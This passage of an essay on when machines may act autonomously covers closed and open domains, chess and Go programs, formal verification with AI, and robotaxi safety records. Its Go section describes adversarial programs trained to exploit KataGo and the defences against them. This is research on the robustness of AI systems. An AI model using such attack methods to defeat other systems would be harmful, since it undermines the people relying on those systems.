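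Bainbridge recommended regular practice, on a simulator if operators can't take control of the real system. Practice would help with takeovers that designers expect, such as a failed sensor or a closed lane. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators can't rehearse for situations the designers left out.

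## Tasks whose relevant variables are fully captured

A chess program needs no fallback for situations its designers left out, because the rules of chess define every possible situation. Chess is a closed domain, meaning that all the relevant variables are listed and available to the program. A street is an open domain, where unlisted variables may matter. People can close a domain by definition, with rules that settle what exists, or by construction, with barriers that keep unlisted factors out. They can also treat a nearly closed domain as closed and correct the exceptions by hand.

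### Rules, fences and stock records

In chess, the result depends on the position, whose turn it is, which special moves are still allowed, and a few facts about earlier moves that decide when a game is drawn. A photograph of the board would not show all of this, so a program that received only the photograph would have a specification gap even in chess.

The exact rules matter too. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them, and a rule called ko prevents endless repetition. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) compares a simple version of this rule with a stricter one that forbids recreating any earlier whole-board position. On a 4-by-7 board, perfect play gives Black all 28 points under the simple rule but a margin of only 12 under the strict one. The strict rule also makes the game's history a relevant variable, because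 the same position can be won or lost depending on which positions came before it. Closure by definition therefore fails if a program built for one set of rules plays under another, or doesn't receive all the information the rules refer to.

Factories close a domain by construction when they fence off a robot arm. The arm follows the same path whether or not someone is in the way, so engineers add a gate that cuts the arm's power when the gate opens. In Jackson's terms, they change the world so that the assumption in A, that nobody is within reach of a moving arm, is true.

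Where a fence would get in the way, they can use a scanner that stops the arm when a person approaches. A common safety standard, ISO 13855, sets the minimum distance S between the scanner's boundary and the danger as

S = KT + C

where K is the speed of a person, T is the time the machine takes to stop, and C allows for an outstretched arm. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a stopping time of half a second and 0.85 metres for the arm, S is 1.65 metres. Somebody running at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres before the robot stops.

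Workers can bypass fences. Kenji Urada, a worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, died in 1981 when a robot pushed him against another machine. According to a UPI report at the time, unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada had apparently jumped over it.

Driverless metros work in a similar way. Tunnels and walls keep people off most of the track, and platform doors close off the platform edge, so the control system needs little more than the trains' positions and speeds and the state of the doors. But platform doors also create a narrow gap beside the train. In January 2022, a passenger on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 died after getting caught in this gap. Nuremberg's driverless lines have no platform doors, so their safety depends more on sensors that stop a train if somebody falls on the track.

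A stock-control program works in a domain that is only approximately closed. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores used the term "systematic domains" for areas of work that people have already organised into definite objects and rules, and thought computers were well suited to them. In an inventory, for example, tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, as long as nobody steals, breaks, misplaces or wrongly scans anything. Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman reported in 2008 that 65 percent of nearly 370,000 stock records at one retailer were inaccurate.

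The program cannot detect some of these errors. Suppose it reorders a product when the recorded stock falls to 2, and the record shows 3 although the shelf is empty. Nobody can buy the product, so the record stays at 3 and the program never reorders. Shops keep such systems useful by sending people to count the stock.

### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a robotic arm that moved physical chess pieces broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Chess Open. In the video, as The Washington Times (2022) described it, the arm removed a piece and the boy quickly moved one of his own onto the same square. The arm then reached for the new piece and caught his finger. Adults needed about 15 seconds to free him. He came back the next day to finish the tournament, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022).

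Nothing in these reports suggests that the robot had trouble playing chess. A chess program treats a capture as instantaneous and does not represent the players' hands. A robot arm needs several seconds to take one piece away and put another down, and a child can reach across the board in that time. The robot was safe only if no hand was in the way while the arm was moving, and neither the rules of chess nor a barrier ensured this.

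The same program on a phone could have played the same moves without hurting anyone. Whether a task is closed therefore depends on both the task and the interface. Chess is closed as a game, but the designer of a chess machine still has to ask what else the machine can touch.

AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) reported that the robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident. It may have avoided incidents mainly because most players wait for the arm to finish moving. If so, no number of games against patient players would have tested how the robot behaves when a player doesn't wait.

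### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A system can have all the relevant variables and still use them badly. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and beats human professionals. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The new program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to predict its replies. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

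The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game by passing while some of the attacker's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead, but the rules KataGo was set to use counted them as alive. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9 percent of these games. One could call this a requirement gap, since the written rules differed from the game most people play.

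After the researchers had stopped KataGo from passing too early, a new attacker learned to lure it into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. This attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97 percent when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. It still won 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million search visits per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the technique and used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

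KataGo had the whole position and the correct rules, so its specification was complete. Its failure to judge a shape that an amateur can learn to recognise was therefore a performance limitation.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already begun starting some practice games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network was vulnerable because it focused on local patterns. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

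| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Fixed attacks were also easy to defend against. The December 2023 version, for example, never lost to the original attacker. But the researchers could always train a new attacker that won.

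One of the new attacks, which didn't use rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then could not recapture, because the rule against repeating positions forbade it. It made this blunder even though it had trained with that rule and its network received an input marking the moves the rule made illegal, so the relevant variable was available to it.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the ring attack's estimated success rate from 70 to 24 percent, measured on 24 games by the original attacker. An attacker trained against the new network would probably succeed more often, given what happened to the other defences.

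Such flaws are easier to look for in Go than in driving, because a simulated game of Go is a real game. Attackers can practise by computer, and every weakness they find is genuine. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, although in their experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

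On a small enough Go board, a program can prove the best result. Kharma and Schintke's solver did this for the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes. The full 19-by-19 board has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for any search to cover.

### What a proof about software covers

Some software also has a closed domain. For example, the only input to a library that decodes images may be a string of bytes. There are 256¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible strings of ten bytes. A computer testing a million a second would need 38 billion years to get through them all, but a mathematical proof can cover every one.

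The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that controls the memory each program may use. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale (2025)* puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor and memory work as described and that the start-up code is correct.

Hardware can violate a proof's assumptions. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that in many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row could change bits in adjacent rows. A program could therefore alter memory it had no permission to write. A proof that assumes memory keeps what was written to it remains valid, but its guarantees do not hold on such a chip.

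Engineers can include more of the hardware in the proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a framework for verifying a small operating-system kernel, with help from AI agents, against a detailed model of a computer that includes interrupts, shared memory and power failures. The model makes many unstated assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to check that it matches the chip.

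With AI, such proofs take much less work to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic's AI, Claude, started from existing tests that run a library on many generated inputs and turned them into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense in such a setup, because a small, trustworthy checker rejects any invalid proof.

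The work exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. But the guarantees cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment, and most phones and servers use other processors.

Not crashing is also a modest requirement. A decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy it. To prove more, someone has to state what the correct output is, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that this can be the harder part. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the experiment, which used 21 known bugs that each broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 8 of the bugs when it tried to write informal proofs of correctness from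 the source code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke.

Models are getting better at working out the rules. Using code review instead, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs from the source code alone and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15, though recent models also remembered several of the older bugs from training. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in one benchmark, while a stricter scoring method accepted 81.3 percent. However, someone had already described what each program in that benchmark should do.

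### Proving the right statement

Smith regarded mathematics as a special case because it largely studies models and abstract structures, which leaves little distance between the model and the world. Events outside the model can't affect whether a theorem is true. But somebody still has to write the theorem down, and if they state it incorrectly, a computer can verify a flawless proof of something they didn't intend.

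On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states it in roughly this form:

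For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Suppose somebody replaced the conditions on s with "the real part of s is greater than 1". The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be true because it applied to nothing. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

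The people who verified Alpöge's work therefore checked the proof and the statement separately. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This showed that the proof did not assume its own conclusion.

Independent checkers, which guard against errors in Lean itself, also accepted the proof. *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one such error, a bug in Lean's core that briefly let through a false disproof of another famous conjecture in the summer of 2026. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof have themselves been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*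 (2026).

Verifiers used two comparison tools to confirm that the statement Alpöge had proved was exactly the one already in Mathlib, so neither he nor Claude could have made the problem easier by rewording it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test because a statement weakened by mistake would probably be too weak to prove them.

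No program can confirm that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is what Riemann meant. People have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are tiny compared with the 17 million lines of proof. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the hypothesis meant long before anyone proved it. The requirement for a delivery robot is much harder to settle, since people may not agree on what counts as being in the way.

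### The cost of closing a domain

Closing a physical domain usually makes it less flexible. A fenced robot takes up extra floor space, and production stops whenever somebody has to go inside. If the robot cannot locate parts, they must arrive in the same place every time, so a new product may require new equipment around the robot. Platform doors work only if every train has its doors in matching positions and stops within a few tens of centimetres of the right place. Some robots can work beside people without a fence, but they generally have to move more slowly or use less force.

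Keeping a machine's domain closed may also depend on how the people around it behave. Tech Newsday's *Chess Robot Breaks Seven-year-old Boy's Finger In Russia* (2022) reported that after the accident in Moscow, Sergey Lazarev, president of the city's chess federation, said the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws. He also said that a player has to give the robot time to respond and that the boy had hurried, which would mean that keeping the robot's domain closed depended partly on a seven-year-old waiting long enough.

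In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots carry shelves around a fenced floor and bring them to workers at the edge, who pick out the goods. The robots have an orderly space to themselves, and the workers handle a wide variety of objects at a pace the robots help set. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal reported that serious injuries had been about 50 percent more common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its others. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation, and the warehouses may have differed in other ways, but faster and more repetitive work is a plausible cause.

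Cities could make driving easier to automate by fencing off the roads and letting people cross only at gates, as motorways already keep pedestrians out, but much of the burden would fall on pedestrians. In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested the less burdensome approach of asking people to be lawful and considerate around self-driving cars. Some people would still cross where Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe, however, and a car that relied on them not to would have the same specification gap as Uber's.

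## Arguments about when autonomy is justified

Cities won't fence off every street, so people have to decide whether a machine may act alone where its model is probably incomplete. Six criteria come up repeatedly in arguments about this. Each is sensible, but relying on any one alone gives poor answers in some cases.

### Six criteria

The strictest criterion for autonomy is that the system should have information about every relevant variable. A chess program on a phone meets it, but the chess-playing robot arm that broke a boy's finger in Moscow did not, because it had no information about his hand. No car on an ordinary street could meet this criterion, and neither could a human driver. Meeting it also doesn't guarantee good results, since KataGo had the whole Go position and still lost to a program that amateurs can beat.

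A more practical criterion is that any harm should be small or reversible. A spam filter that moves suspicious messages to a separate folder can make mistakes every day without doing much damage, because the owner can check the folder. A single mistake by a computer that launches nuclear missiles could do catastrophic, irreversible harm. Small harms can also add up, so a limit on the size of each stock order, for example, is little protection without a limit on the total. In August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of stock orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

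People may also accept a gap if someone or something can detect it in time. When a thermostat fails in an occupied house, the occupants feel cold hours before the pipes freeze. The collision behind Waymo's recall over police hand signals gave almost no warning. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the junction looked clear once cross-traffic had hidden the officer, and the other vehicle came out from behind a large obstruction. A monitor could have caught this only if it included the rule the car lacked, that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight.

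People usually trust software because it has worked in real use, but that experience justifies trust only under similar conditions. A self-driving car can have enough experience for city streets but too little for freeways. Waymo's cars have carried passengers on city streets for years, but the company launched its freeway service only in 2025 and has since paused it twice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

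Another criterion is that the machine should do better than the alternative. Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Whether a machine meets this criterion can depend on which alternative it is compared with. A robotaxi that is safer than a tired driver may still be more dangerous than the bus its passenger would otherwise have taken.

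Finally, somebody should be answerable when an automated system causes harm. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, describes a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and she landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi dragged her 20 feet to the kerb. Cruise paid her about $10 million, California regulators fined the company for not being fully truthful, and General Motors later shut Cruise down.

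A human driver who blocks an ambulance can face a fine or even jail, but accountability is less clear when a robotaxi does it. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that it was not clear how federal regulators would punish a company for this. Accountability gives companies a good reason to look for specification gaps, but penalties come after the harm, and there might be nobody left to impose them after an accidental nuclear war.

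Strength on one criterion can partly make up for weakness on another. If a system's mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, its owners can deploy it with little experience and gain more as they use it. They can't learn this way when a single mistake could start a war, so such a system would have to do extremely well on the other criteria.

### The case for withholding autonomy

Smith's 1985 argument about nuclear weapons contains a general case against letting machines act alone in open domains. It has roughly these steps:

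1. A computer acts on a model that leaves things out, but its actions affect the whole world.
2. In an open domain, nobody can guarantee that the model includes everything relevant.
3. The computer's instructions will therefore sometimes be wrong for the situation.
4. People get through such situations by using judgment and taking responsibility, which computers can't do.
5. So a computer should not act alone where a wrong action would be disastrous.

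The third step is a little too strong, since some systems may never encounter a relevant omission. Much of the dispute, though, is about the fourth step, which Smith illustrated with a soldier going to war. The soldier's instructions are bound to be incomplete, and an army can court-martial a soldier who follows orders to murder civilians. People expect soldiers to notice when an order no longer fits the situation.

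A less dramatic example is the Waymo that tried to overtake a moving police roadblock. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan recalls being confused by one of these roadblocks on first moving to California. Hogan reasoned that an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind.

Smith's 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea into a distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation that computers do very well, and Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* gives chess programs as an example. Judgment, in Smith's summary, is deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. According to *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024), Smith thought a system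 capable of judgment would have to care about the difference between truth and falsehood in the world. Smith held that nothing in AI as then conceived came close.

Smith's distinction doesn't settle who should make a particular decision. A task in an open domain might need judgment only once in a million decisions, and a machine might do the rest better. It's also unclear how much caring matters for safety, since a car can stay behind a police officer without caring about the officer. AI systems have become much better at interpreting unfamiliar scenes since 2019, and researchers can measure how often a system responds appropriately to them, but nobody has a good test for caring. The distinction may still matter for decisions where values conflict and people disagree about which response is appropriate.

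David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, made a case that doesn't depend on what machines can understand. In the 1980s, the US government planned a system to shoot down nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its computing on 28 June 1985, the day the symposium with Smith's paper opened in Budapest. The argument in Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, runs roughly as follows:

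1. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about its targets, and an enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle.
2. Large programs become reliable only after people have tested them in realistic conditions and repaired them in use.
3. Nobody could test this system realistically, and the battle would be too short for people to intervene or make repairs.
4. So nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting it.

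Parnas supported the second premise with experience. The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

Parnas was also sceptical about fallbacks. He had seen computer systems degrade safely only when designers could predict the likely failures from past ones, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and deadlines were flexible. None of these conditions would hold in a missile attack. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's fallback also lacked spare capacity.

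Parnas had seen proofs of correctness only for programs of fewer than 500 lines. Engineers can now use AI to prove things about much larger programs, so that part of his argument is out of date. But he also said that nobody had a trustworthy specification to prove missile defense software against. That objection still stands, because no proof technique can supply facts about missiles that an enemy hasn't yet built.

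The argument is very persuasive about missile defence, but it doesn't extend to every open domain. Robotaxis drive every day in the conditions they are meant for, and their makers can study their failures and change the software. Parnas's second premise describes how people could come to trust such a system. The case against robotaxis must therefore rest on their record, or on something like Smith's fourth step.

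### People have partial models too

The most obvious reply to Smith is that people also leave things out, and Smith agreed. Borning describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when the US military command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. Andrew Goodpaster, an American general, reportedly feared that this would set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Without any computer error, people had begun to fit unrelated events into the pattern they feared.

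People can also override a machine that is right. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, because a misleading instrument reading suggested the system had too much water. Smith used the accident to describe a dilemma. If designers leave people out, nobody can correct the machine's mistakes, but if they include people, they can no longer be sure how the whole system will behave.

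Some decisions have to be made faster than people can make them. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of an impact, so there is no time for the driver to approve it. People also get tired, drunk and distracted, and make many ordinary errors that machines avoid.

Smith said that a computer that could decide within seconds to annihilate Europe ought to make us uneasy, but so should a person who had to decide in the same few seconds, because no reasoning could do justice to the situation in that time. He therefore didn't conclude that a person should always decide. He suggested using treaty negotiations to look for ways to slow the weapons down.

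Two false alarms support him. On 3 June 1980, according to Borning, screens at the US Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines and then from the Soviet Union. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The officers in charge had doubts, because NORAD's own equipment showed no attack and the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. A faulty chip had filled in the number of missiles with random digits. The other false alarm, in November 1979, began when a test tape with a simulated attack reached the live warning system, and it lasted six minutes.

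Borning says the procedures of the time gave people long enough to notice that something was wrong. The officers could also compare the screens with other information. A person who has only the machine's output and ten seconds to approve it can do little more than agree.

How long people have to decide is partly a design choice. A missile from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to reach the United States, and radar could detect it about halfway through its flight. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a country fires its own missiles before the attacking ones land, so people have to decide within those minutes. A country that waits until it has confirmed an attack has much longer, but its missiles on land may not survive. Submarines at sea reduce that problem. Both false alarms also came at fairly calm times, which helped the officers. Borning expected people to judge worse in a crisis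 and to be less willing to dismiss a warning.

Slowing down isn't always possible, such as when a car is already skidding. But where people can easily gain time, such as by driving slowly past roadworks, the extra time may prevent more harm than replacing the person with a machine, or the machine with a person.

### A comparison in numbers

An invented example can combine several of the criteria. Suppose that in every million decisions, a machine makes 10 ordinary errors and a person makes 50, and that each of these errors costs 1. In 20 of the million cases, something that the machine's designers left out affects the right decision, and a failure costs 10. The machine fails in each of these cases unless it detects that something is wrong. A person fails in 10 percent of them. The person's total cost is

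50 + 20 × 0.1 × 10 = 70

If d is the share of the 20 cases that the machine detects, and detection costs nothing, the machine's total is

10 + 20 × 10 × (1 − d) = 10 + 200(1 − d)

With no detection, the machine's loss is 210, three times the person's, although it makes only a fifth as many ordinary errors. It does better than the person only if d is greater than 0.7.

Detection is not free, however. Suppose the machine hands each case it detects to a person, who still fails 10 percent of the time. Each one then costs 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, and the machine's total becomes

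10 + 200(1 − d) + 20d = 210 − 180d

Now d has to be greater than about 0.78. Monitors also raise false alarms. If each false alarm wastes 0.1 in delay, 200 of them add 20 to the total, and the machine has to detect about 89 percent of the cases. With more than 400 false alarms per million decisions, it would do worse than the person even if it detected every case. That rate, 0.04 percent, is far below the 5 percent at which researchers commonly test detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A machine with such a detector would need a response to alarms that causes much less delay than asking a person.

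The number of cases with an omitted feature is also uncertain. If there are g of them per million, and fallbacks are again free, the machine does better when

d > 0.9 − 4/g

| Cases with an omitted feature, per million | Person's total | Share the machine has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | None |
| 10 | 60 | More than 50% |
| 20 | 70 | More than 70% |
| 40 | 90 | More than 80% |
| 100 | 150 | More than 86% |

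If the features omitted from its specification seldom matter, the machine should have autonomy even though it can't detect them. If they often matter, it should have autonomy only if it can detect them nearly as well as the person can handle them.

Suppose the machine detects 75 percent, and its designers think there is an 80 percent chance that g is 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is 100. If g is 10, the expected loss is 35 with the machine and 60 with the person. If g is 100, it is 260 with the machine and 150 with the person. Weighted by the designers' probabilities, the average loss is 80 with the machine and 78 with the person, so the person is the slightly better choice even though the machine would probably do better. Designers who considered only the likelier value of g would wrongly choose the machine.

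The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because the two unknowns are connected. Designers measure d on the omissions they have thought of. If there are many more they haven't thought of, their monitor will probably miss a larger share of those.

The stakes and the time available also matter. If each failure with an omitted feature causes a loss of a million instead of 10, ordinary errors hardly count, and the machine has to detect about 90 percent of the unusual cases to match the person. The person's total loss is then about 2 million, but it would fall by about nine tenths if more time and a second source of information reduced the person's failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. In the original example, a rushed person who fails in half of the unusual cases causes a loss of 150, and the machine then has to detect only 30 percent of them to do better. The argument for keeping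 a human in charge is therefore much weaker if that human does not have enough time.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Nobody has measured d for a robotaxi, but researchers can compare crash totals directly, because the totals include crashes caused by ordinary errors and by omitted features.

Waymo publishes the largest comparison. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same places. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

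The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have to report even trivial bumps, while many human drivers never report theirs, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos. Jacobs gives the resulting rates in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

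| Outcome | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Crash worth reporting to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by place and type of crash. IIHS found a 76 percent lower crash rate in Phoenix and a 35 percent lower one in San Francisco, but a 4 percent higher one in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. In Waymo's more recent figures, Austin has 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The company's cars have 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can't do much to avoid being hit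 from behind, although needless braking may cause some of these crashes.

According to Zipper, Philip Koopman pointed out that Waymo's cars in California travel about half their miles without a passenger, so fewer people are there to get hurt. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper whose writer disclosed being married to a Google employee, answered that an empty car's airbags still open in a serious crash. The reduction in airbag deployments is similar to the reduction in injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a little of the difference.

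Henry Liu, who directs a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways and adjusts for where its cars drive in each city, which addresses much of this objection but perhaps not all of it. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Liu also wanted an independent analysis, and IIHS has since provided one. Carol Flannagan, another Michigan researcher, said in a comment Waymo published that the consistency of the results across cities supports them.

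The benchmark also includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. Waymo uses a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road in some of its other research, but can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It also lacks public data on taxi drivers, who might be the fairest comparison. The average is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace its present mix of drivers, but not for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend.

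It remains uncertain how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, and the ratio of miles to deaths can easily mislead. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and a different car then killed the rider. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, divided miles by deaths and told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than that of average Americans, who drive about 80 million miles per death.

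The Argument objected that Raifman's method counts every death in full against Waymo, although other vehicles were in the same crashes. It estimated that human-driven vehicles travel about 56 million miles for each fatal crash they are in, compared with about 64 million for Waymo. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 270 million. The objection is right, but one more crash would change any of these figures a lot. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

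Some objections concern future safety more than past records. Koopman wants companies to restart their mileage counts after major software updates, because a bad update could suddenly make a safe fleet dangerous. Missy Cummings argues that nobody can judge a driverless car without information about the remote workers who help it. US Senator Markey (2026) found that companies' standards for these workers vary widely. The trend so far is encouraging. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars.

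There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a better injury record on city streets than the average driver. That evidence doesn't cover deaths, freeways, snow or other companies. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage.

If cheap, pleasant rides make people travel more, the extra miles could offset the lower crash rate. But if robotaxis replaced all human driving and kept an 82 percent lower injury rate, traffic would have to grow more than fivefold to bring injuries back to their old level.

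### Whether a better average excuses new failures

Robotaxis also do things that human drivers seldom do. They have stopped dead in a power cut, and they have driven into crime scenes where police had drawn their guns. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found new difficulties for emergency crews as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Zipper treats such mistakes as a reason for doubt. The Argument replies that people should ask how often they happen, compared with the crashes that robotaxis avoid. (It adds that human drivers certainly do drive into floodwater.)

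This is the right question for harms that appear in crash records, because a broken leg is just as bad whether a strange mistake or an ordinary one caused it. People outside the car seem to benefit too. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injure cyclists.

But crash records leave out some of the harm. The Waymos that delayed an ambulance in the San Francisco power cut put the patient at risk without hitting anybody. In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", and the agency described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. These delays would cancel out the benefit in Waymo's figures if they had caused about 55 deaths or serious injuries that nobody attributed to its cars. That seems unlikely, but apparently nobody is counting the deaths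 and injuries that such delays cause.

Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. This matters because a city can cope with one blocked junction a day for a hundred days much more easily than with a hundred at once. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. Three Waymos entered the same closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame in November 2026. In Wuhan, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget.

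On the other hand, a company can correct a whole fleet with one update, whereas every new generation of teenagers has to learn not to speed. This would be a strong argument for tolerating new failures for a while if the corrections worked reliably, but some of Waymo's have not. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update and a recall. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that state officials made the same complaint about closed freeway lanes.

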